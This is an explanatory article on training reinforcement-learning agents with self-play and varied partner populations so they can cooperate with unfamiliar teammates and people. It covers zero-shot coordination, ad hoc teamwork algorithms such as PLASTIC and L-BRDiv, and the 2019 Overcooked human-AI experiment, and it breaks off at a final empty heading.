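# Training AI agents with varied partners so that they can cooperate with people

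## Cooperating with a partner never met before

Training with varied partners is a way to prepare an AI agent to cooperate with people it has never met. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in a simulated task, collects a reward when the task goes well, and changes its policy (the rule by which it picks each action from what it has observed) to collect more. A two-player task also needs a second player. People are too slow and too expensive to play the enormous number of games that training takes, so developers simulate the partner. The easiest partner to simulate is a copy of the agent itself, and researchers call training with such copies self-play.

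Agents trained through self-play often score very well with copies of themselves and poorly with people. One remedy is to replace the copies with a partner population, a set of simulated partners that behave in different ways. This is meant to teach the agent to adjust to any partner, but it might only learn to handle a larger set of habits. The two outcomes can be hard to tell apart by watching the agent play.

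Most of the experiments use common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward. Two that appear often are Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for the soups they serve, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on one another's hints.

### Where self-play works and where it fails

Self-play became known for its success in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a sound self-play algorithm converges on a minimax strategy, which gets the best possible result against the most damaging opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that a player with such a strategy does not lose on average in a balanced game, whatever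 the opponent does. It therefore matters little that the agent never met a human in training, since an opponent who plays oddly may give points away but cannot make the agent lose on average.

A human's mistake helps the agent in a competitive game but hurts it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human then errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the human plays the matching move, but the human errs again and both players get 1, the lowest payoff available.

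Two agents can fail to cooperate even when neither makes a mistake. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a minimal example in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. One run of self-play may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Each resulting agent plays optimally with a copy of itself, but the two earn nothing when paired with each other. Like driving on the right, *a* and *b* are conventions, which are workable ways to coordinate that succeed only if both partners follow them. More computing power does not help an agent find the convention that people use, because nothing in the game favours it. The clearest example from Bakhtin and colleagues is that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

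In cooperative games, agents trained by self-play also stop trying alternatives early, because once two copies have found a way that works, neither gains by trying another way alone. In a zero-sum game, each improvement on one side gives the other side something new to exploit, so training keeps producing new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call the resulting agents "brittle and stubborn collaborators" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

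### Two names for the problem

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. The teammates may be hand-written programs, trained agents or people. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions that define the problem. The players have had no chance to assign roles or train together. The agent cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, although its actions may influence what they do. Everyone shares a goal, though some teammates may also have goals of their own.

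Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting. In the strict sense, both agents are trained with the same algorithm. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe the problem as choosing a learning algorithm that several firms should all adopt so that their agents work together, when the firms build them separately and cannot compare strategies.

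Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one. If the levers are identical, they can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, agents trained by self-play still settle on one of the full-value levers, and agents from separate runs match about one time in nine. The algorithm that Hu and colleagues propose, Other-Play, randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during training, so an arbitrary choice among them scores poorly. Its agents all pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that strangers can single out, and they match every time.

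These agents succeed without adapting to their partners because the algorithm leads them all to the same convention. An agent placed with arbitrary teammates cannot count on succeeding without adapting. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination in this strict sense as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive the same reward. Many authors now use the term more loosely for any first meeting with a stranger, including a person.

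### Training for the average partner

Methods based on a partner population share one objective. Write S(π, p) for the expected score when an agent with policy π plays with partner p. Given a population of n partners, training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = [S(π, p₁) + S(π, p₂) + … + S(π, pₙ)] / n.

The best response to a partner or population is the policy that earns the most reward with it on average. In practice, training only approximates a best response. Developers usually build the partners first, then freeze them and train the agent with them. A frozen partner still acts, and may react to events in the game, but its policy no longer changes. Strouse and colleagues explain that freezing the partners forces the agent to adapt to them, because they cannot adapt to it.

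A small game shows what the objective rewards. In each of ten rounds, two players choose left or right and then see each other's choice. They score 1 each time their choices match. Half the partners in the population always choose left and half always choose right. The table gives the expected score of three policies.

| Policy | With a left partner | With a right partner | Average, even split | Average, all partners left |
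|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Guess at random once, then copy the partner's last move | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Start left, then copy the partner's last move | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

When half the training partners go left and half go right, copying the partner nearly doubles an agent's score, so training rewards it. If every training partner goes left, an agent that always goes left scores 10. Starting left and then copying also scores 10, and copying after a random first guess scores half a point less on average, so training does not reward learning to copy.

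The cases in between matter more in practice. Let q be the share of partners who go right. Starting left and then copying beats always going left by 9q points a game, which is 4.5 points at an even split but only 0.09 if one partner in a hundred goes right. A population can therefore contain the right variety and still give the agent almost no reason to adapt to it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) raise this concern in *ConventionPlay* about existing populations, in which partners found by reinforcement learning may crowd into a few easy conventions. They correct for this by drawing a convention at random, then a partner who follows it, so that rare conventions are drawn as often as common ones.

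Training with a well-balanced population of partners does not guarantee that an agent will adapt to each one. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes and scores nothing. Both then see the answer, so an attentive guesser could work out a stranger's code within a few rounds. A single agent trained with a small pool of signallers did about as well as a system that chose among several specialists. With larger pools, the single agent fell behind and settled on a fixed compromise that ignored much of the difference between partners. Ni and colleagues suggest that training finds this compromise first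 because an adaptive policy is harder to learn, requiring several strategies and a memory of the partner.

Training with varied partners also leads the agent into more positions. This widens its state coverage, meaning the share of the task's possible situations that it has met in training. The effect is hard to see in the left-right game, which has almost no situations to cover, but a kitchen has a great many. Jha and colleagues describe a grid game in which two players must reach different goals. An agent trained with a population might well learn to go up when its partner goes down, but if the goals are moved a few squares, it fails because it has never been in those positions before. Conversely, an agent may do better with unfamiliar partners simply because fewer positions are new to it, without having become any better at reading its partner.

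### Convention, adaptation and deference

A person who finds an agent easy to work with may have met one of three quite different things.

An agent may cooperate well with a person only because the two already share a convention. Such an agent behaves the same way with every partner, so pairing it with a partner who follows a different convention reveals that it doesn't adapt. For example, an agent that always goes left scores nothing with a partner who always goes right, from the first round to the tenth.

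Adaptation means changing one's behaviour in response to a partner's to raise the shared reward. A direct test is to change the partner in the middle of a game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) switched to a partner with a different strategy halfway through, and a version of the agent that could not revise its early estimate of the partner lost reward in the second half. Another approach is to look for improvement over a series of games. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compares people, language models and computer-use agents across five types of partner, and finds that only the people's success rates rose consistently, though not always by a statistically clear margin. It also tracks hesitation, because players who merely grow more cautious can make fewer errors without learning anything about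 their partner.

An agent defers when it follows the human's choice even though its own reward favours another. The left-right game cannot test for this, because the agent gets the same reward for matching on either side and so loses nothing by copying the human. A test needs the human's choice to conflict with the agent's reward. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) set up such a conflict with two bottles on a table. Participants steered a robotic arm with a joystick and chose which bottle it should grasp first. The experimenters then set the robot's policy so that the other bottle was the optimal goal. A robot that still goes for the participant's bottle is deferring.

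A team can do better if the agent sometimes keeps to its own plan instead of adopting its partner's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a related task in which a person and a robot carry a table. The robot estimates how willing the person is to change, follows the preference of those who seem set on it, and guides the others towards a better way of doing the task. Across several such experiments, teams did better than when the robot only followed, and people trusted it about as much. An agent that maximises the team's score therefore has a reason to defer only to people it cannot get to change.

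Training with partners that never adapt can hide an agent's incentive to steer. If each training partner keeps to one convention, the agent learns to follow, since following is the only way to score. Sriraman and colleagues argue that it then "defers unconditionally", even to a partner who could easily have switched to something better for both. This looks like deference to an observer, but the agent follows because it could not influence any of its training partners, and the same reward would teach it to steer partners it could influence.

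Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should defer to people. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they really want can always do better than one that follows the orders literally. They also find that this advantage shrinks when the robot's model of the person is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

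### What a team score leaves out

Suppose an agent and a person average 9.5 in the left-right game. The agent may have guessed once and then copied a person with fixed habits. Or the agent may always go left, and the person may have guessed once and then copied the agent. The score is the same in both cases, even though the person did all the adapting in the second.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired 36 university students with four agents in the cooking game Overcooked. Each agent had been trained with a partner population. They counted useful hand-overs, in which one cook's action sets up the other's and the object ends up in a finished soup. The correlation between score and hand-overs was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, but 0.19 in one where either could. In the second kitchen, the agents did not complete 70 to 98 per cent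 of the hand-overs that the students began. Some of these may not have been intended as offers, because the count includes anything useful set down on a counter. But even when a scripted partner was deliberately passing onions, two of the four agents never took one.

Low scores can also mislead. No agent can average more than 5 with a partner who chooses left or right at random every round, so a 5 with that partner is perfect play. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, therefore divides each score by the best score any known agent has achieved with the same partner. This correction depends on a good estimate of the best possible score. The library's developers found that training a new agent from scratch with one partner often gives too low an estimate, which inflates the tested agent's corrected score.

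### Agents, proxies and people as test partners

The easiest test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Usually the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's chance events. Researchers compare agents' average score with their own training partners to the average across runs, and a large gap means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Agents from different developers would also differ in their code. To check whether that matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents in 22 variant implementations. They discarded 11 whose agents scored too low even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another, so varying only the seed was a fair shortcut, at least for that one algorithm in one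 game. Still, cross-play within an algorithm only tests agents with partners trained the same way. The lever-pullers pass it perfectly but would score nothing with a person who chose one of the full-value levers.

Testing with a human proxy, a model trained on human play, comes a step closer to testing with people. Developers usually make a proxy by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. The proxy can play thousands of games and show whether an agent copes with human habits and errors. However, the recordings typically come from people playing with other people, so they hold little evidence of how someone would respond to this particular agent. Unlike a person, a cloned model also does not keep learning. *CooT* (2025) similarly contrasts human partners, who adapt to the agent, with simulated test partners, whose preferences are fixed. Partners that cannot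 learn are still useful for testing whether the agent adapts, because any improvement in the score over repeated games must come from the agent.

Only tests with people can show whether an agent works with people. People are also the hardest partners to interpret, because they adjust to their teammate and compensate for a weak one, and this counts towards the team's score. Studies therefore often ask participants about the experience too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested their agents in cross-play, with a cloned proxy and with 73 people, who also rated how well each agent adapted to them. Because these ratings record only impressions, an experimenter has to examine the moves to establish which player changed what they were doing, and when.

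## Ad hoc teamwork: recognising what kind of teammate one has

An agent can adapt by working out what kind of teammate it has and responding to suit. Research on ad hoc teamwork developed this approach, at first with robot soccer players. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a player that joins a team of strangers. Every player had a playbook of team plans with a role for each member, but the newcomer's playbook differed from the others'. The newcomer learned over hundreds of games which plans worked best, and it predicted which roles its teammates would take.

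In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed the problem as a challenge to the field. Their example is a group of strangers in a park, not all of whom share a language, who rush to help an injured cyclist. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. A good teammate has to judge quickly what the others can do and choose its own role accordingly. To measure this ability, Stone and colleagues proposed replacing a random member of a working team with the agent, and repeating this across many teams and tasks. Of two agents tested this way, the one with the higher average score is the better ad hoc teammate.

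Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork: the agent has not coordinated with its teammates beforehand, it cannot control them, and they mean to cooperate. Under the first assumption, the agent can still have general knowledge from earlier teams. The third means that the agent does not need to guard against exploitation. For example, if a soccer teammate dribbles when a pass looks better, they have probably seen a chance to score.

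Stone and colleagues illustrate how an agent can influence a teammate it does not control with an example in which two players take turns on three slot machines. The agent knows what each machine pays on average and can play any of them. Its teammate knows nothing about the payouts, can only play the two worse machines, and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The agent can sometimes earn more for the team by playing one of the worse machines to show its teammate what that machine pays.

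### How PLASTIC identifies a teammate

Stone and colleagues pictured a complete ad hoc teammate as an agent with a toolbox, holding one tool for each class of teammate, and a method for telling the classes apart. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Making Friends on the Fly*, turned this picture into an algorithm called PLASTIC. It has four steps:

1. Build a library of teammate types before meeting the new team. A type is a model that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A programmer can write it by hand, or the agent can learn it by watching past teammates.
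2. Assign each type a starting belief, meaning the probability that the new teammate is of that type. Barrett and colleagues start with equal beliefs.
3. After each action by the teammate, raise the belief in the types that made the action likely and lower the others.
4. Choose the action that should earn the most under the current beliefs, then return to step 3.

One version, PLASTIC-Model, does step 4 by simulating many possible futures. It samples a teammate type for each simulation according to the probabilities it currently assigns, so an agent that is still unsure plans for several kinds of teammate at once. Soccer is too complicated for this, so PLASTIC-Policy learns an approximate best response to each past team in advance and uses the one for the most likely team. PLASTIC-Policy is faster during play but stores one policy per team, whereas PLASTIC-Model can combine its models of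 individual teammates to represent teams it has not met before.

The standard way to update a belief is Bayes' rule. Multiply the old belief in each type by the probability that this type gave to the observed action, then divide by the total over all types. Suppose the library holds types A and B, each with a belief of 0.5, and the teammate takes an action that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The new belief in A is

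(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

A second such action raises the probability to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94, and after five it is above 0.99. A few moves are enough to identify the teammate's type when the types differ clearly and one of them fits the teammate.

### When no type fits

An agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer its teammate's type cannot conclude that every type it considers is wrong, because its beliefs across those types always add up to 1. Suppose it considers two types equally likely at first: A, which takes the first of two possible actions 80 per cent of the time, and B, which takes it 20 per cent of the time. The real teammate takes it 60 per cent of the time, so in 50 moves it might do so 30 times. The odds in favour of A are then 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one, even though A would be expected to take the first action 40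 times. The agent becomes almost certain that its teammate is type A and plays the best response to that type.

Bayes' rule can also discard a good type too early. If a type gives an action a probability of zero and the teammate takes that action once, the belief in the type falls to zero and never recovers. A type that predicts almost at random survives. Barrett and colleagues therefore use a gentler rule, which multiplies the belief in each type by

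1 − η(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the type gave to the action and η is a setting of at most 0.5. The beliefs are then rescaled to add up to 1. With η at 0.5, the first action in the example raises the belief in A only to 0.60, and the agent needs seven such actions to pass the 0.94 that Bayes' rule reaches in two. In return, a type that ruled the action out keeps half its weight before rescaling.

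Barrett and colleagues state that their rule converges on the right type whenever the library contains it, but this can fail when the teammate acts partly at random. The rule favours a confident prediction that is usually right over accurate probabilities. For example, the library might contain a correct model of the teammate who chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time, and a type that always chooses that action. With η at 0.1, the value used in the soccer tests, the wrong type has about twice the weight of the right one after 100 typical moves.

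If a teammate's type is missing from the agent's list, a gentler update cannot add it. Barrett and colleagues instead let the agent watch the new team briefly and combine what it sees with its records of past teams to build an extra model. For teammates who change type during play, Mirsky and colleagues describe letting the agent's beliefs drift back towards their starting values, so that it can reconsider a type it has dismissed. Other agents have no fixed list and use a neural network to infer the partner's strategy.

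### Students' predators and soccer teams

Barrett and colleagues first tested PLASTIC in a pursuit game, in which four predators on a grid try to surround a randomly moving prey. The agent took the place of one predator. Computer science students at Bar-Ilan University had written the others for coursework that did not mention ad hoc teamwork. One class supplied 29 teams and another 12.

The agent had a library of only four hand-written types, none of which matched the students' programs. Together with teammates from the 29-team class, it caught the prey an average of 13.36 times in 500 steps, compared with 9.97 for the students' own complete teams. Much of this gain may have come from planning rather than from recognising the teammates, because an agent that looks several moves ahead can improve on a weak program without knowing much about its teammates. Before play began, the four types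 predicted the students' predators only slightly better than a random guess, scoring 0.098 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect knowledge.

Experiments that change the library but keep the same planner give better evidence about recognition. Barrett and colleagues had the agent learn one type from each of 28 student teams, watching each team for 50,000 steps, and then placed it in a 29th team. It still beat the students' complete team. Adding the 29th team's type to the library raised its score, and telling it which type was correct raised the score again. Adding a model learned from watching an unfamiliar team for 100 steps also helped, and a model learned from only 10 steps helped about as much.

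The soccer test was a simulated attack on one goal. Six of the seven possible teams had finished in the top eight of the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, and the seventh was a code release that many teams in the league build on. The agent learned a policy for each team over 100,000 practice games. For comparison, Barrett and colleagues trained a single policy on the data from all seven teams. This pooled policy scored in 38.2 per cent of games with two attackers against two defenders, and in 35.0 per cent with four against five. PLASTIC did significantly better, from the start in the smaller version and from the third game in the larger one. It soon matched an agent that knew in advance which team it had joined.

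After five games, PLASTIC assigned the highest probability to the correct team 90 per cent of the time. A method that chose among the same seven policies by trial and error needed about 1,750 games to catch up with the pooled policy in the smaller task and 12,000 in the larger one. That method learned only from the result of each game, while PLASTIC learned from every movement its teammates made.

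The pooled policy chose its actions from the current positions on the field and kept no record of earlier play, so it had little chance of telling teams apart. PLASTIC's advantage over it shows that an agent can do better by recognising its team than by using one compromise policy for all teams. However, every team in the soccer test was one of the seven in the library, so the test measured only recognition of familiar teams. Only the pursuit game tested the agent with unfamiliar teammates. Neither game included people or teammates that learned during play.

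PLASTIC adapts to its teammates without copying them. Barrett and colleagues considered having a newcomer behave like the rest of the team, but decided against it because copying poor teammates limits how much the agent can help.

### Choosing which teammates to learn from

Few tasks come with dozens of teams already written by students, so researchers generate teammates by reinforcement learning. Repeating the training with different random seeds, however, may not produce teammates that differ in useful ways. A common alternative is to train each teammate to score well with its own intended partner and badly with the partners of the others. This can produce teammates that sabotage the game for anyone who does not act exactly like their intended partner, and an agent learns little from training with them.

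In *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) choose training teammates according to the responses the agent will need. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any one policy would leave some teammate without a best response. The training population should contain at least one teammate for each policy in the minimum set. Variety among teammates adds nothing to coverage if it doesn't change the best response, so one policy may be enough for two teammates who take different routes to the same place.

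One of their test games shows how rewarding incompatibility can miss part of this set. Two players on a grid each walk to a corner, and both receive a reward that depends on which pair of corners they reach.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

If a teammate always heads for one corner, the best response is to go to the same corner, so the minimum coverage set has four policies. An agent that has only learned to go to A or B would score 6 with a teammate who goes to C, when it could have scored 8.

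Suppose a training method rates a population of four teammates by adding up their scores with their intended partners and subtracting α times their scores with one another's partners. A population with one teammate for each corner gets 36 − 48α. A population with two teammates who go to A and two who go to B gets 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. The method therefore selects the population with duplicates over the one that covers every corner.

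Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed penalty with a set of conditions. Each intended partner must do better with its own teammate than any other partner does, and better than it does with any other teammate. Duplicates break these conditions. During training, the algorithm puts more weight on the conditions the population fails to meet. It found all four corners, while two rival methods missed some. In a foraging game where players can collect three objects in six possible orders, it found five of the orders in three training runs and four in the remaining run.

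Rahman and colleagues then trained agents with the teammates from each method and paired them with unfamiliar, hand-written teammates, such as one that always walks to the nearest corner. L-BRDiv's agents scored significantly higher in three of four games. The fourth was a version of the corner game in which every matching pair gave the same reward and every mismatch gave none. In that game, the other methods also found all four corners, and one of them did slightly better than L-BRDiv.

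All of these games had two players and only a few sensible strategies. In larger games, no one can check every possible teammate to find the minimum coverage set, so developers must decide in advance how many teammates to generate. The agent must still learn to recognise which response suits its teammate. In the signalling game of Ni and colleagues, a single agent trained with a large pool of partners settled on a compromise instead.

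### Ad hoc teamwork in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods need less information than PLASTIC, whose agent could see every player's position in the pursuit game. *RecBayes* (2025) identifies a team when the agent sees only part of the situation, and never requires a full view or a record of the teammates' actions, even in training. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) combines logical reasoning about the task with models of teammates that the agent can revise quickly. Its agents work in a simulated home and use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to anticipate upcoming goals.

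Other methods still start from a list of types. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list and recordings of earlier play to choose among candidate policies for an agent such as a warehouse robot. The method accepts a policy only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it respects limits on unwanted behaviour such as collisions, and it returns no policy if none passes. The guarantee assumes that teammates will behave as they did in the recordings whatever policy the robot follows, which is doubtful for people working in the same aisle.

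Results still depend on which partners an agent trains with. *Assistax* (2025) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot assists a person. In one deliberately hard test, the robot trained with the five simulated people who cared most about speed and was then tested with 625 others. It did much worse with the new partners, mainly because it adapted poorly to their preferences. The gap shrank considerably with more training partners, or when training and test partners were drawn evenly from the whole population.

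*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that agents trained with a population often adapt little to partners outside it. It tests how agents that learn from their history of play with a teammate handle unfamiliar teammates and, separately, unfamiliar layouts. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends ad hoc teamwork to language models, which can coordinate by talking.

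*JaxAHT* compared ad hoc teamwork algorithms with equal computing budgets in foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. No algorithm did best in every task, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in tasks where players take different roles.

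## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: self-play agents meet people

PLASTIC's tests involved no people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to measure how much a self-play agent's score falls when its partner is a person instead of a copy of itself. They also tested whether an agent would do better with people if it trained with a model of human play.

### The game and its five kitchens

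Two cooks move around a kitchen on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Both players receive 20 points for each soup served. At every step, a player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or uses something depending on what the player is facing. A game between a person and an agent lasts 400 steps, or one minute. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so coordination problems come from the partner's behaviour rather than hidden information, as *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out.

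Carroll and colleagues designed most of the five kitchens, or layouts, to pose a particular coordination problem, and trained separate agents for each.

| Layout | Arrangement | What the players must coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Moving without blocking each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Dividing the work to suit each player's side |
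| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Going round in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and plates in one room, pots and serving counter in the other | Passing items across, since neither player can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round |

### Cloning a human partner

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left about 16 games per layout, each around 1,200 steps long. They split these games into two groups and trained a separate model on each using behaviour cloning. One model became a training partner, and the other served as the human proxy for testing.

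Because there were so few games to learn from, the clones received 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the kitchen. They sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a fixed rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place. Most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

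The agent designed for people trained by reinforcement learning with the first clone as a frozen partner. It therefore learned an approximate best response to a single model of human play rather than to a varied population. In most layouts, it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let it do all the work. The gradual switch was unnecessary in Forced Coordination, where the clone could not score without help.

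Carroll and colleagues compared this clone-trained agent with a self-play agent, an agent from population-based training, and the first clone itself. They also tested a planner, which works out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, takes its own first step, and replans after seeing what its partner did. Planning took so much computation that they could test it in only two layouts.

### Why population-based training produced little variety

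Population-based training was designed to tune an algorithm's settings, such as how quickly an agent learns. Carroll and colleagues used a population of three agents. In each round, they trained every pair of agents together, then replaced the worst agent with a copy of a better one, slightly altering the copy's settings. They expected training with several partners might make the agents more robust than self-play would.

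In a cooperative game, however, this procedure tends to remove differences between partners. Suppose two of the three agents always go left in the left-right game and the third always goes right. The third scores nothing with either of the others, so the procedure replaces it with a copy of an agent that goes left, and the whole population then follows one convention. Even without replacement, the agents can settle on a shared habit, because all three are learning at once and each scores more by matching the others.

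The small population may have made this worse. Strouse and colleagues later trained 32 agents together without the replacement step, and these agents did significantly better than self-play agents. The researchers suggest that a population of three may have caused diversity to collapse in the 2019 experiment, although their version of the game and their learning algorithm also differed from the original.

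### Separating human error from failed coordination

Each agent played 100 games with the human proxy for each of five random seeds. The self-play and population-based agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled even to match the clone. The agent trained with the clone did better with the proxy than either of them.

Carroll and colleagues allowed for the proxy's own weaknesses by training another agent directly with it and calling the pair's score the "gold standard". Suppose two copies of a self-play agent score 200 together, the self-play agent scores 80 with the proxy, and the gold standard is 140. The drop from 200 to 140 reflects the proxy's own limits, and the further drop from 140 to 80 reflects how poorly the self-play agent suits its partner.

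The self-play and population-based agents scored well below the gold standard, so the proxy's mistakes explained only part of their losses. The clone-trained agent came closer, and its remaining gap reflects the difference between the clone it trained with and the proxy it was tested with.

The gold standard may be too low in Asymmetric Advantages. In one of the two starting positions, an agent paired with the proxy outscored two self-play agents, which suggests that reinforcement learning had not produced an agent that played the proxy's role as well as possible.

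The planner did even better with itself than the self-play agents did with themselves, but far worse with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible. A planner that could predict the proxy exactly did much better. One that used the other clone to predict the proxy often got caught in loops and scored little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from these players to make planning feasible, so nothing broke the loops.

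### The results with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each played all five layouts with one of three types of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all layouts, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

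The clone-trained agent did best in layouts where the clone was a good model of people and reinforcement learning also worked well. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent and a human partner outscored pairs of people. In the other position in Asymmetric Advantages, training had gone badly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model of people, so the agent had learned to expect behavior that differed from that of its human partners.

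These results leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent still did significantly better than the population-based agent, but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Some real users also test new partners, so this second analysis is relevant to how the agents would do in practice.

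The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way. People noticed and kept clear, but the proxy could not learn to do so. These adjustments helped the self-play agent more because it had more awkward habits. The comparison is also imperfect because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the study with people and updated only the simulated results.

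### Did the agent learn to adapt?

Carroll and colleagues attribute the gains to the agent adapting to the person, though they describe the observations behind this, which come from watching games, as speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait for someone to deliver that pot's soup while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots, depending on the situation. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes similar habits in other layouts. For example, the self-play and population-based agents in Counter Circuit had learned only to pass onions over the counter, leaving the plates and soup to their partner.

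In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents played as if traffic would go one way for each part of the task. They kept colliding with people coming the other way until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions, but when carrying a plate to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter route even if someone was in the way.

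This agent was more flexible, but like the pooled soccer policy, it had no memory of earlier play. It could react to where a person was standing or what they were holding, but it could not learn during a game that the person preferred to go clockwise. Following someone around the ring also doesn't show that the agent was deferring to them, since either direction can work equally well. The agent did not give way on the plate run, where doing so would have meant a longer trip.

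A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with one may expose an agent to a wider range of states. Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that this, rather than the clone's likeness to a person, explains the gains. Population-based training should also have made agents more robust, but those agents had the same trouble with people. And a planner can handle any situation, even one it hasn't met before, yet it also did badly with the proxy.

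The argument from population-based training is weak because three agents trained this way may become very similar. The planner's failure is better evidence, because it must have come from wrong assumptions about its partner. This shows that such assumptions are enough to cause failure, but not how much of the reinforcement learning agents' trouble came from unfamiliar situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score. To test this, they propose training a single agent to work in any kitchen.

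### Testing agents in unusual situations

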